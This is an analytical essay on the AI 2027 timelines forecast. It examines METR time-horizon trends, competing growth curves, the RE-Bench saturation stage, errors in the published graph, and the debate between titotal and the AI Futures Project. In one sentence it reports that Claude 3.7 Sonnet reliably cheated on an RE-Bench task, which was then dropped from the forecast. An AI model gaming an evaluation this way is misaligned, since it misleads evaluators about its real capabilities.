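Ge and colleagues measured fit by the average squared error in the horizons, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithms of the horizons. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, three times GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes, so the newest few AIs largely determine the score. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss counts the same for any AI. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not directly comparable.

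Its second argument concerns what has been driving progress. Ge and colleagues treat an AI's horizon as the product of two abilities:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here *d* is the release date, *b* is the ability of the base model and *r* is the extra ability from training it to reason at length. For AIs without such training, *r* is zero. The γs are constants. If *b* and *r* are both sigmoids, reasoning can keep the total rising after base models start to level off. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

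The authors prove a general version for *k* technologies whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. Before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last, its logarithm is roughly

$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k-\frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

where *x* is time and α is the spacing. The slope of this expression is *k* − *x*/α, so the growth rate falls steadily towards zero at the last midpoint. Doublings therefore take longer and longer throughout the period, unless researchers add a new technology. This is a coherent reason to expect a plateau, but it doesn't explain why horizons grew faster after 2024 than before.

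The fit of this two-part model is weaker evidence than it looks. The version with sigmoids had a squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version in which both abilities grow exponentially. But setting γ₂ to almost zero turns the exponential version into a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of only 340. The exponential version's error of 2,875 must therefore come from the fitting method, which aimed to predict success on individual tasks, rather than from the exponential shape.

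On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it does not fit sigmoids because the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR also rejected a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a finite date, because an exponential fitted the AIs released up to March 2025 much better. That result does not rule out AI 2027's curve, which bends much more gradually than a plain hyperbola over the years already measured. A plain hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, while AI 2027's curve is proportional to that time raised to the power −6.58.

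Later horizons refute the single sigmoid. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came too late to be included in the fit, did not rule out the curve because its error bars reached below the implied ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of the later Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the low end is above the ceiling. The two-part model is harder to test because its last midpoint was only in June 2026. Ge and colleagues had presented both models as a warning that extrapolations are fragile, and still considered continued exponential growth plausible.

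### Tasks longer than 30 hours

A curve fitted to past horizons can't show what happens on tasks longer than any in the data. METR's January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The longest tasks in the set take a person up to about 30 hours. The horizon Jurkovic requires is eight times that, and the one Lifland requires is nearly 700 times.

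In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. They checked their estimates by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Their two models were more accurate than METR's straight-line assumption on all twelve measures.

Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates for the AIs, which do not use human time as a scale, rise over the years in almost exactly the same pattern as METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures the length of task an AI can do. The distinction matters for the dispute over AI 2027 because horizons can grow at a different rate from ability. If ability improves steadily and each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, horizons grow exponentially. If each doubling adds less difficulty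 for tasks of several months, as Kokotajlo's argument about shared skills implies, the same steady improvement makes horizons grow superexponentially. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the present pattern will continue for longer tasks, and say each doubling could just as well add more difficulty.

The study also found that repeated attempts add less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, an AI's runs at a task would all have succeeded or all failed about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Running the same AIs more often on the same tasks would therefore do little to tell the curves apart, while new and longer tasks would help.

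### The curves against later horizons

A simple test starts three curves at AI 2027's value of 15 minutes in April 2025 and leaves out the research speed-up. The table compares these curves with METR's 80% horizons on the dates METR published them. Using the AIs' release dates instead would make some of them look slightly better against the curves.

| Date | METR's 80% horizon | 7-month doubling | 4.5-month doubling | *d* = 0.9 |
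|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 minutes (GPT-5) | 23 minutes | 29 minutes | 29 minutes |
| December 2025 | 27 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks) | 35 minutes | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| January 2026 | 42 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, revised tasks) | 40 minutes | 69 minutes | 77 minutes |
| May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes (Claude Mythos) | 55 minutes | 1.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| December 2026 | | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |

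The figure for Claude Mythos comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which took it from the business professor Ethan Mollick and gives no error bars. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had not expected horizons of three to four hours until the end of 2026.

GPT-5 fell between the two exponential curves. Claude Opus 4.5 was behind all three curves on METR's original tasks but just ahead of the 7-month curve on the revised ones. Claude Mythos was about a month ahead of the superexponential curve, three months ahead of the 4.5-month exponential and a year ahead of the 7-month one. METR's usual margin of error runs from half to double the published figure, so Claude Mythos could lie on either of the faster curves. To lie on the 7-month curve, its true horizon would have to be less than a third of the published figure. The change of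 tasks adds some uncertainty, because the 15 minutes came from the original set and the figure for Claude Mythos from the revised one, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by more than half. Still, the result counts against a return to the old pace by spring 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about whether growth was exponential or superexponential.

Cotra had a similar experience with the 50% horizon. In January 2026 she predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. She did not take the exact number literally, but she judged her forecast much too conservative.

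titotal remarked in 2026 that METR's exponential had held up better than AI 2027's curve. For 2025 this was right. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called its 80% horizon strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential line, which on the published graph reached four hours by the end of the year. That December METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 27 minutes, below even the 35 that the 7-month trend gives.

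By May 2026 the remark needed qualifying. An exponential curve could still reach the new figure, but only if it doubled about every 3.6 months from April 2025. That is close to METR's pace for 2024–25 and about twice as fast as the long-run trend. AI 2027's curve did much worse once it included the research speed-up. In titotal's plot, which used Jurkovic's medians and the published code, it reached about 250 hours in mid-2026, roughly 80 times the horizon of Claude Mythos. The hyperexponential curve reached the same level at the same time, so two of titotal's six curves had failed within about a year.

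When METR added Claude Mythos to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The warning applies most directly to the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies a 50% horizon of 12 to 19 hours, a range that includes the 16-hour limit.

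This makes it hard to settle the question by waiting. The 4.5-month exponential and the *d* = 0.9 curve differ by only a factor of 1.3 in May 2026 and 2.2 in December. By April 2027 they differ by a factor of nearly four, at 10 and 38 hours, and that gap might be large enough to detect given METR's usual error bars. But 38 hours is longer than any task in the set, and the corresponding 50% horizon would be longer still.

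METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its updated evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the originals, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. AIs did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

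Work inside AI companies also produces much shorter horizons than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same AIs' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon. Lifland had allowed for such a gap when he raised his requirement from six months of real work to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. Raising that factor to 40 would add only one more doubling of the horizon, which takes 4.5 months on the exponential curve and less on the superexponential one. A widening gap would matter more, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026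 than either the scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

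## The benchmark fit that the simulation did not use

METR's tasks are tidier than the work inside an AI company, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method is meant to estimate the difference in months. According to titotal, when critics attacked the simpler method, the authors pointed to this one, their preferred method, because it depends less on the horizon curve. titotal thought it was in many ways worse, since modelers who add complications have to justify them or risk building in the answer they want.

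### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

In each RE-Bench task, an AI or person starts with working code, such as a slow training script, and improves it as far as possible. The tasks have no pass mark. Leaving the code unchanged scores 0, and matching an expert's reference solution scores 1. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the highest-scoring one.

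Lifland and colleagues set the saturation level, their estimate of the best human's score, at an average of 1.5. They used only five of the seven tasks, leaving out one because an AI could do well on it by luck if it tried often enough, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

After saturation, an AI has to pass a series of milestones, each harder than the last. The table gives the forecasters' median time for each stage. The first row is in calendar months and comes from titotal's reading of the settings. The other rows are in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

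| Stage | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Score 1.5 on RE-Bench | about 22 | about 12 | as Lifland |
| Time horizon | Well-specified projects of about a month, changing up to 10,000 lines of code | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
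| Parallel projects | Work across several connected codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | All this with 30 times as many copies as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's stages after saturation add up to 42.5 months of progress. The research speed-up shortens these stages but not the wait for saturation, because the forecasters gave saturation as a calendar date. At Lifland's medians, the published speed-up formula reduces the 42.5 months to about 22, so the wait for saturation is about half of the total. Adding the two periods gives a date in late 2028, close to his published median of December 2028.

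This is only a rough check, because the median of a sum of lognormal delays is larger than the sum of their medians. The simulation also assumes that if one gap is long, the others probably will be too, which produces more very late dates. The model slows the growth of computing power and of the research workforce after 2028 or 2029, which further delays runs that last beyond then. titotal compared Lifland's results with and without the research speed-up, and found that removing it made the median four years later but hardly changed the most likely date.

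### Where an S-shaped curve levels off

To estimate when AIs would saturate RE-Bench, Lifland and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time:

$$S(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}}$$

*S* is the score, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how fast the score rises and *t*ₘ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly an exponential:

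$$S(t) \approx L\,e^{-k t_m}\,e^{kt}$$

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in the product *L*e^(−*kt*ₘ). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/*k* leaves that product unchanged, so both curves fit the early scores equally well. A forecaster can tell them apart only by seeing growth slow. The score's proportional growth rate is *k*(1 − *S*/*L*), which falls linearly as the score rises. At a score of 0.2, that rate has fallen by 10% if the ceiling is 2.0 and by 14% if it is 1.4, a difference too small to detect from a handful of noisy record scores.

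titotal showed the problem by letting a fitting program choose the ceiling. The resulting curve had almost levelled off already, which would mean that AIs never reach 1.5. titotal did not believe this either, but argued that the data could not rule it out.

The authors had instead drawn the ceiling at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with 0.25 as its standard deviation. They wrote that changing the ceiling "doesn't change the forecast much", since a change of 0.25 moved saturation by about half a year. titotal objected that both values they had tried, 1.75 and 2.25, were above the 1.5 needed for saturation. With a ceiling of 1.4, saturation would never occur. The authors later added "within this range" to their claim.

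Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that it made no sense to give weight to a curve that levels off at about 0.5 when reference solutions already score 1.0. The AI Futures Project later added that it had based its ceiling on METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores and on the best human results.

The authors were right to reject the free fit. A human solution that scores 1.0 proves that the ceiling is at least that high, and a forecaster should use that knowledge. But that score doesn't show that AIs can reach 1.5, let alone 2.0. The authors' average of METR's estimated ceilings was 1.67. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* averages the theoretical maximum for each task and gets 1.82. Although both averages cover all seven tasks rather than only the five in the forecast, 2.0 was still a generous choice.

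Later scores also refute the free fit. Epoch AI gives the record as 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) puts Gemini 3 Pro at 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.27 in February 2026. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

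These scores are only roughly comparable with the ones in the forecast. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests on a different set of five tasks, including the two that Lifland and colleagues left out. Google DeepMind also gave the AI a total of 32 hours per task, twice as long as in the forecast.

Even with the later scores, the date depends on the assumed ceiling. A logistic curve through Epoch AI's two records reaches 1.5 in October 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, in February 2027 if it is 1.67 and in September 2027 if it is 1.55. As the ceiling gets closer to 1.5, each further reduction delays the date more. The authors claimed that the ceiling mattered little, which was therefore true of the range they tested but not of every plausible value.

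### Saturation dates set by hand

The benchmark fit did not affect the simulation. titotal found that the code contains no function that uses RE-Bench data. The saturation date comes from the variable `t_sat_ci`, which holds a range that each forecaster typed in. The May 2025 update did not change this.

| Source | 80% range for saturation |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 |
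| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal at first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, believing that it never mentioned the forecasters' ranges. In fact they were in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal had looked only at the later summary. titotal corrected the post and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still thought the write-up implied that the simulation used the fit.

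Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" the ranges. The AI Futures Project defended using judgement to adjust a fitted result when there is reason to think the extrapolation is wrong, and said Lifland had thought this extrapolation left out too much uncertainty. It also pointed out that using the fit directly in the simulation would have given every forecaster the same ranges.

Lifland's adjustment is easy to defend. The fit's range reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and the authors warned that it did not represent what they believed. For example, it leaves out the possibility that scores stop following a logistic curve, so a cautious forecaster should widen it. Lifland widened it mostly towards later dates, because delays could be long.

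Jurkovic's range is harder to justify. The write-up's only specific reason for departing from the fit was that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, so the fit probably overestimated the pace of progress. That is a reason for later dates, but Jurkovic's range starts and ends earlier than the fit's. titotal put the range's peak in mid-to-late 2025, but the best score Epoch AI found at the end of that year was still well below 1.5. The fit would have been a better guide than the judgement that replaced it, at least for the earliest dates.

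### Two inconsistent doubling times

Starting at saturation required estimates of its date, the horizon at that point, the horizon's doubling time and how much AI was speeding up research. Lifland reasoned that an AI that saturates RE-Bench would succeed on about 60% of eight-hour tasks. Based on METR's gap between 50% and 80% horizons, he estimated that raising the required success rate from 60% to 80% would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, to around 2.5 hours. Reaching a work-month of 160 hours from there takes six doublings.

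The growth curve makes little difference over so few doublings. If the first takes 3 months, six take 18 months on an exponential curve and 14 on the superexponential one. In the May update, delaying superexponential growth moved this method's median by only one month, and in the opposite direction from the simpler method's. The authors were therefore right that their preferred method was less exposed to objections about the curve, but this was because it relied on more estimates that nobody could check.

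titotal also found it odd that Lifland and Jurkovic chose the same range for the horizon required at this stage, after differing by a factor of eighty in the simpler method. This is less strange than it looks. Lifland had raised his earlier requirement to ten years partly to allow for difficulties missing from METR's tasks, and the later stages of this method count those separately.

titotal's objection to the doubling time is stronger. The forecasters' median was 4.5 months in early 2025 but 3 months at saturation, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then. The simulation used the shorter time in every run, including those labelled exponential, where the doubling time is supposed to stay constant. Such a run in effect speeds up before saturation and then stops speeding up.

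The AI Futures Project agreed that this was not ideal. It had tried to balance the two cases with a single estimate, and it said that the horizon stage played too small a part for the difference to matter much. But that stage makes up 18 of Lifland's 42.5 months of progress after saturation. In an exponential run with a doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take 27 months, which would delay the superhuman coder by about five calendar months at his medians. The authors also had a reason for some of the reduction that applies to exponential runs too. They thought that an AI with the required horizon on METR's tasks would already exceed their milestone in other ways, such as coping with poor feedback.

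When titotal plotted the horizon stage against METR's data, Lifland's exponential curve was far from the past measurements. It looked as if progress would stop for two years and then resume. The AI Futures Project replied that the two were not directly comparable, because the horizon stage measures task length by the time top experts take. These experts work faster than METR's testers, so the same AI has a shorter horizon on this scale. Correcting for this would raise both curves perhaps fivefold, which would help the superexponential curve match recent AIs but leave the exponential one a poor fit.

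The other inconsistency concerns large codebases. Lifland estimated that handling them was equivalent to two more doublings at 3 months each, then halved the total to 3 months because nothing else about the tasks would get harder. But the simulation's doubling time is already 3 months at saturation, so in a superexponential run it should be shorter by this stage. titotal counted eight doublings between the two points and got a doubling time of 1.2 months. Counting six, as above, gives 1.6. The AI Futures Project conceded that the objection "might be true". Correcting the estimate with the 1.6-month figure would make the forecast earlier, but only by less than a month and a half.

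### How the forecasters estimated the gaps

titotal said little about the other gaps, apart from noting that there is no good way to check guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. The write-up shows how loose some of them were. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed how many months AIs would lose without repeated scored attempts, how much of the full problem that represented and how much of it earlier stages would already have solved. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, which has a median of 6. Multiplying them as independent lognormal distributions gives a median of 4.2 months and a range of about 0.7 to 27.

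FutureSearch's median for the same gap was 18.3 months. One of its concerns was that AIs on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An AI that depends on constant scoring may do much worse on work that nobody can score automatically, though FutureSearch expected AIs to depend less on it by the time they reached this stage.

In December 2025 the authors reported a mistake in Lifland's estimate of the gap for cost and speed. He had not properly separated making each AI faster from running more copies. The corrected calculation gives about 0.7 years from RE-Bench data and 1.9 years from Epoch AI's price data, both longer than his median of 6.9 months.

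### Removing RE-Bench from the model

titotal's most basic objection was that the RE-Bench stage had no purpose. METR's data already gave a current horizon and a trend, so the simulation could have started from those instead of from guesses about what they would be at saturation. The AI Futures Project wrote that it "basically" agreed and blamed time pressure. Kokotajlo and Lifland had explained earlier that the stage was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's paper on time horizons.

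The group's next model has no RE-Bench stage. It extrapolates the time horizon from the present and lets the user add a single gap at the end, rather than separate gaps for different abilities.

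## The published graph and the claims of rigour

Like the RE-Bench fit, the AI 2027 graph of steeply rising time horizons did not come from the simulation. It appeared in a side note to the scenario, headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo posted versions of it elsewhere, and it reached many people who had never heard of the timelines model.

### A curve drawn beside the model

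The graph plots 80% horizons on a logarithmic scale. Dots mark past AIs, and a curve rises beyond them to reach tasks several years long in March 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the scenario. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier.

titotal compared the graph with the forecast and found several mismatches. The simulation shortens each doubling by 10%, not 15%, a difference that alone brings the infinite horizon 15 months closer at the model's median settings. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, which is a full doubling too high, or 4.5 months of progress at the model's median pace.

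The published graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest AIs in METR's data. The authors told titotal that these AIs' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal asked why GPT-3's 2 seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's 8 seconds were not. The authors had real reasons to distrust METR's shortest tasks, but the omission also made the curve look better than it did in a later version that included both AIs.

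titotal then tried to work out which version of the model had produced the curve. It could not be the superexponential case without the research speed-up, because the doublings did not shrink by a constant fraction. On the graph, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and going from 16 to 30 seconds only a year, a drop of a third. If the curve did include the speed-up, it should have carried a forecaster's name and settings, and it had neither. Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced it and that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the graph did not represent them well.

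The AI Futures Project later explained that Lifland had drawn the curve using a simplified version of the time-horizon-extension model, with no separate term for AI's help with research. He used the steeper 15% as a crude substitute for that help. He set the curve to reach roughly his own required horizon at the date in the story, so it illustrated the scenario rather than anyone's median forecast. He had planned to replace it with a real simulated run but ran out of time before publication.

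### The 15% applied to the wrong quantity

Well after titotal's critique, the group found an error in the code that plotted the curve. Lifland had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the one before, but the code applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the horizon's logarithm.

A logarithm counts doublings, so doubling the logarithm doubles the count. If the count starts at one second, a horizon of 8 seconds is three doublings. Six doublings give 64 seconds, 12 give 68 minutes, and 24 give about 4,700 hours, or more than two working years. Doubling the logarithm three times therefore covers almost the whole graph, which takes 21 doublings of the horizon. Even if each doubling of the logarithm took equally long, the first would add three doublings of the horizon, the second six and the third twelve, so the curve would be strongly superexponential without the 15%.

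The code contained a smaller error as well. According to the AI Futures Project, the function it plotted was

$$y = e^{0.395\,t^{1.15}}$$

where *t* is time and *y* is the height on the graph, which rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon. This function does not shorten each doubling of *y* by a constant 15% either. The second doubling takes 17% less time than the first, and the third takes 7% less than the second. The group considered this slip minor, because the graph has room for only a few such doublings.

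The reply does not mention that, under this formula, *y* is finite for any finite *t*, so the horizon on the published curve never becomes infinite. The most widely seen graph of the forecast therefore lacked the singularity that Johnson and titotal considered the model's worst feature, and readers could not have discovered it even by extending the curve.

The group compared the published curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The curve was at the edge of the runs' range, with much higher horizons in 2025, but was close to them by the start of 2027. The curve Lifland had intended was also higher than the central run in 2025, but within the range. The group apologised for the bug and for not labelling the graph clearly, but still thought titotal had exaggerated the importance of the graph, which was never captioned as output from the timelines model.

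### New results plotted against the graph

The graph mattered more once its authors began using it to judge new AIs. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini shortly after the group published a blog post on time horizons. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA*, Alexander wrote that the new results fell on "the faster curve we predicted" rather than METR's seven-month trend. Kokotajlo posted that it was much too early to tell, but that the data seemed consistent with AI 2027's superexponential prediction.

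titotal objected that a new result cannot support a model if the curve beside it did not come from that model. Alexander had also posted a graph of 50% horizons labelled as 80% horizons, which he corrected when titotal pointed it out. The timelines forecast makes no projection of 50% horizons at all.

The AI Futures Project replied that its evidence for short timelines would have looked stronger if Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted the model's central run instead of the wrong curve. The published curve was higher than the central run in 2025, so a result that fell on the curve was ahead of the model.

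This is correct if the question is when the superhuman coder will arrive. An AI that is ahead of a run ending in March 2027 is a reason to expect an earlier date. But Alexander was comparing two predictions, AI 2027's and METR's, and for that purpose the published curve exaggerated the support. Suppose that a new result falls exactly on the published curve and that the model's real path lies halfway between that curve and METR's trend on the logarithmic scale. If measurement errors are lognormal, the strength of the evidence depends on the squared distances from the result to each prediction. Let *D* be the distance from METR's trend to the published curve. The result then favours AI 2027 over METR's trend in proportion to

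$$D^2 - 0 = D^2$$

if the published curve is the prediction, but only in proportion to

$$D^2 - \left(\tfrac{D}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{4}D^2$$

if the prediction is the model's real path. The support for AI 2027 is a quarter weaker, because the model's path has missed the result too, though by less than METR's trend has.

The published curve also exaggerated how far later results fell below the model's forecast. By the end of 2025 the curve had reached about four hours, nine times the 27 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. A curve that starts at 15 minutes in April 2025, shortens each doubling by 15% and reaches ten working years in March 2027 would have reached about 1.7 hours by then, nearly four times the measured figure. The model's central run was lower still. Readers who treated the graph as AI 2027's prediction therefore overestimated how well the model fit the results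 in spring 2025 and how far it missed them by winter.

The group conceded that the spring results were only minor evidence at the time, and mostly about how fast horizons were doubling rather than whether growth was superexponential.

### Judgement that looked like measurement

titotal had a broader complaint, of which the graph was one example. titotal thought AI 2027 differed from other stories about AI because its authors presented it as rigorous forecasting. Besides the supplements and code, it had elaborate probability charts and a statement that hundreds of people had reviewed it, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A casual reader might conclude that the dates came from solid data or a strong theory of AI progress, and titotal believed that they came from neither. The story had meanwhile spread very widely. In its first few weeks nearly a million people visited the website,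 and the team spoke at Harvard and OpenAI.

The AI Futures Project stood by its description of the supplements as detailed research, at least by the standards of a field with little data. It added that AI 2027 had gone viral but the timelines model had not, and that the model was never meant to provide most of the project's value.

That spring, Johnson had made the more specific demand that modellers whose results depend largely on a few assumptions state those assumptions first and publish tests that show what happens when they change. The original write-up mentioned the superexponential rule mainly in a table of settings. Johnson did not claim that the authors had hidden it, but argued that their intentions did not matter because readers could not tell how they had arrived at numbers based on intuition. Johnson also thought that anyone who had run the tests with smaller starting horizons,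 and was not already committed to a date near 2027, would have emphasized above all that the two sources of acceleration dominate the result.

Lifland agreed that the rule deserved more prominence. He thought that better structure and more tests would have taken much longer and led to similar conclusions about whether 2027 was plausible, and he did not want to hold back something useful because it was imperfect. That is a fair reason to publish early, but it does not answer Johnson's request, because stating the most influential assumption in the summary would have taken only a sentence. In the May 2025 update, Lifland and colleagues partly met the request by adding an appendix on how much superexponential growth and other settings affect the dates.

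### Whether intuition came first

In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's critique, one commenter concluded that the model's technical details were free parameters that its authors had tuned to fit their intuitions. The commenter still gave those intuitions some weight because the authors had a good record of predictions about AI. But the commenter considered functions that informed people choose to match their expectations a different kind of evidence from a simple trend that they expect to continue. The commenter added that a forecaster who chooses both the function and its sensitive settings by feel might as well draw the graph by hand.

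Lifland said he had tried not to tune the settings to his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said the modelling had moved his own expected date, first earlier and then later, and that Kokotajlo had moved his to 2028 largely because of the timelines model.

Another commenter thought critics had misunderstood the model's purpose. In this commenter's view, the authors already had general arguments that AI might soon be very important. They wrote scenarios that seemed to follow from those arguments, then used the model to check that the scenarios did not require an enormous break from existing trends. The first commenter replied that this check was too easy to pass, since titotal's six curves showed that a modeller with several adjustable settings can find a trend to suit almost any date.

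Lifland's later account of the team's work supports the idea of a consistency check. He told AXRP that he wrote the first version of the scenario in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2027. METR did not publish its time-horizon trend until March 2025. The timelines forecast came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The takeoff forecast, a companion supplement on how quickly AI would advance after the superhuman coder, did influence the spacing of later milestones.

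The year in the title therefore came from Kokotajlo's judgement, and the model came afterwards. The model still had some value as a check, because it could have shown that 2027 was absurd. But FutureSearch ran the more elaborate of the two methods with its own estimates and got a median of 2032, so the method was compatible with 2027 but didn't favour it over dates several years later.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, called the scenario's title very odd because the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. It argued that, by the authors' own beliefs, events would probably discredit the warning just before people needed it. One of the authors replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each forecaster, and that the FutureSearch forecasters with the 2033 median had not written the scenario.

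### Caveats and later disclaimers

The scenario's front page was more careful than titotal's description suggests. As the AI Futures Project pointed out, the page's opening text described the story as a best guess "informed by" trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. In a box on the project's purpose, the authors called their task impossible and compared it to predicting a third world war. They also stated in two notes that uncertainty grew as the story went on.

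The AI Futures Project described its method informally in its blog post on time horizons. It wrote that it had done the same calculation as METR, "but ours was fancier", and that it hoped the project was more than a cool story someone had made up. It also explained that forecasters had estimated the main settings. It said that nobody really knew what horizon a superhuman coder would need and that the figures were guesses, so an attentive reader could tell that the model relied on judgement.

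The timelines forecast had no such warning. Lifland acknowledged this in June 2025, and said that other people's earlier forecasts had frustrated him for the same reason. He had assumed everyone knew that any AGI forecast depends on intuitive estimates. He also thought that showing three forecasts side by side, including FutureSearch's much later one, showed how much the choice of settings mattered. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because people outside the forecasting community might then dismiss the model as useless, though he suspected this could be motivated reasoning. The commenter who had complained about tuning warned that without a disclaimer, a prominent takedown could damage the project's credibility more than a plain statement would.

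In text added in December 2025, Lifland and colleagues say that the forecast is highly uncertain and that intuitive judgement is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also dated their changes to the text about the exponential case and the RE-Bench fit. The group corrected the position of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the website's graph in July, and later issued a revised graph that shows simulated runs next to the original curve.

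These changes answer most of titotal's specific complaints about presentation, but they came too late for people who read the scenario in its first eight months, when it attracted much of its attention. In a December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project treated intuition informed by arguments as a forecasting method in its own right. If the original write-up had been as open about the role of intuition, titotal could still have called the model weak but would have had much less reason to call its presentation misleading.

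### Mowshowitz's defence of the project

Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most detailed outside assessment in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He praised titotal's work and accepted several of its findings. He thought the 15-nanosecond test showed that something was wrong with the model, found Jurkovic's date for saturating RE-Bench unreasonably early, and agreed that the forecasters should have allowed for more uncertainty. He considered the graph flawed, especially because it used 15% and was described as the team's projection, but thought it still gave a rough idea of the forecast.

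Mowshowitz's main objection to the critique was its tone. titotal had put the word "bad" in the title and repeated it in the introduction, and Mowshowitz thought readers would have understood the disagreement without it. He quoted Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who defended the word by arguing that many people read only titles, and that titotal wanted to tell a broad audience that the model did not deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz answered that lowering a project's status is a poor goal for a critique whose substance was so useful.

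He was harsher on the economist Tyler Cowen, who cited the episode as proof that people worried about AI should submit their models to academic journals. Mowshowitz replied that the exchange with titotal was peer review working. The authors had published, an expert had criticised the model in detail, and the authors had paid the expert and corrected their mistakes. A reader of his post objected that journals have good reason to review work before publication, since most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before anyone had corrected it.

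The history of the corrections supports both of them. Public criticism led to a thorough examination of the model and moved Lifland's median by more than two years. But titotal began examining the model only after the story had reached millions of people. titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course because it kept spreading. A less popular forecast with the same errors might never have received such careful scrutiny.

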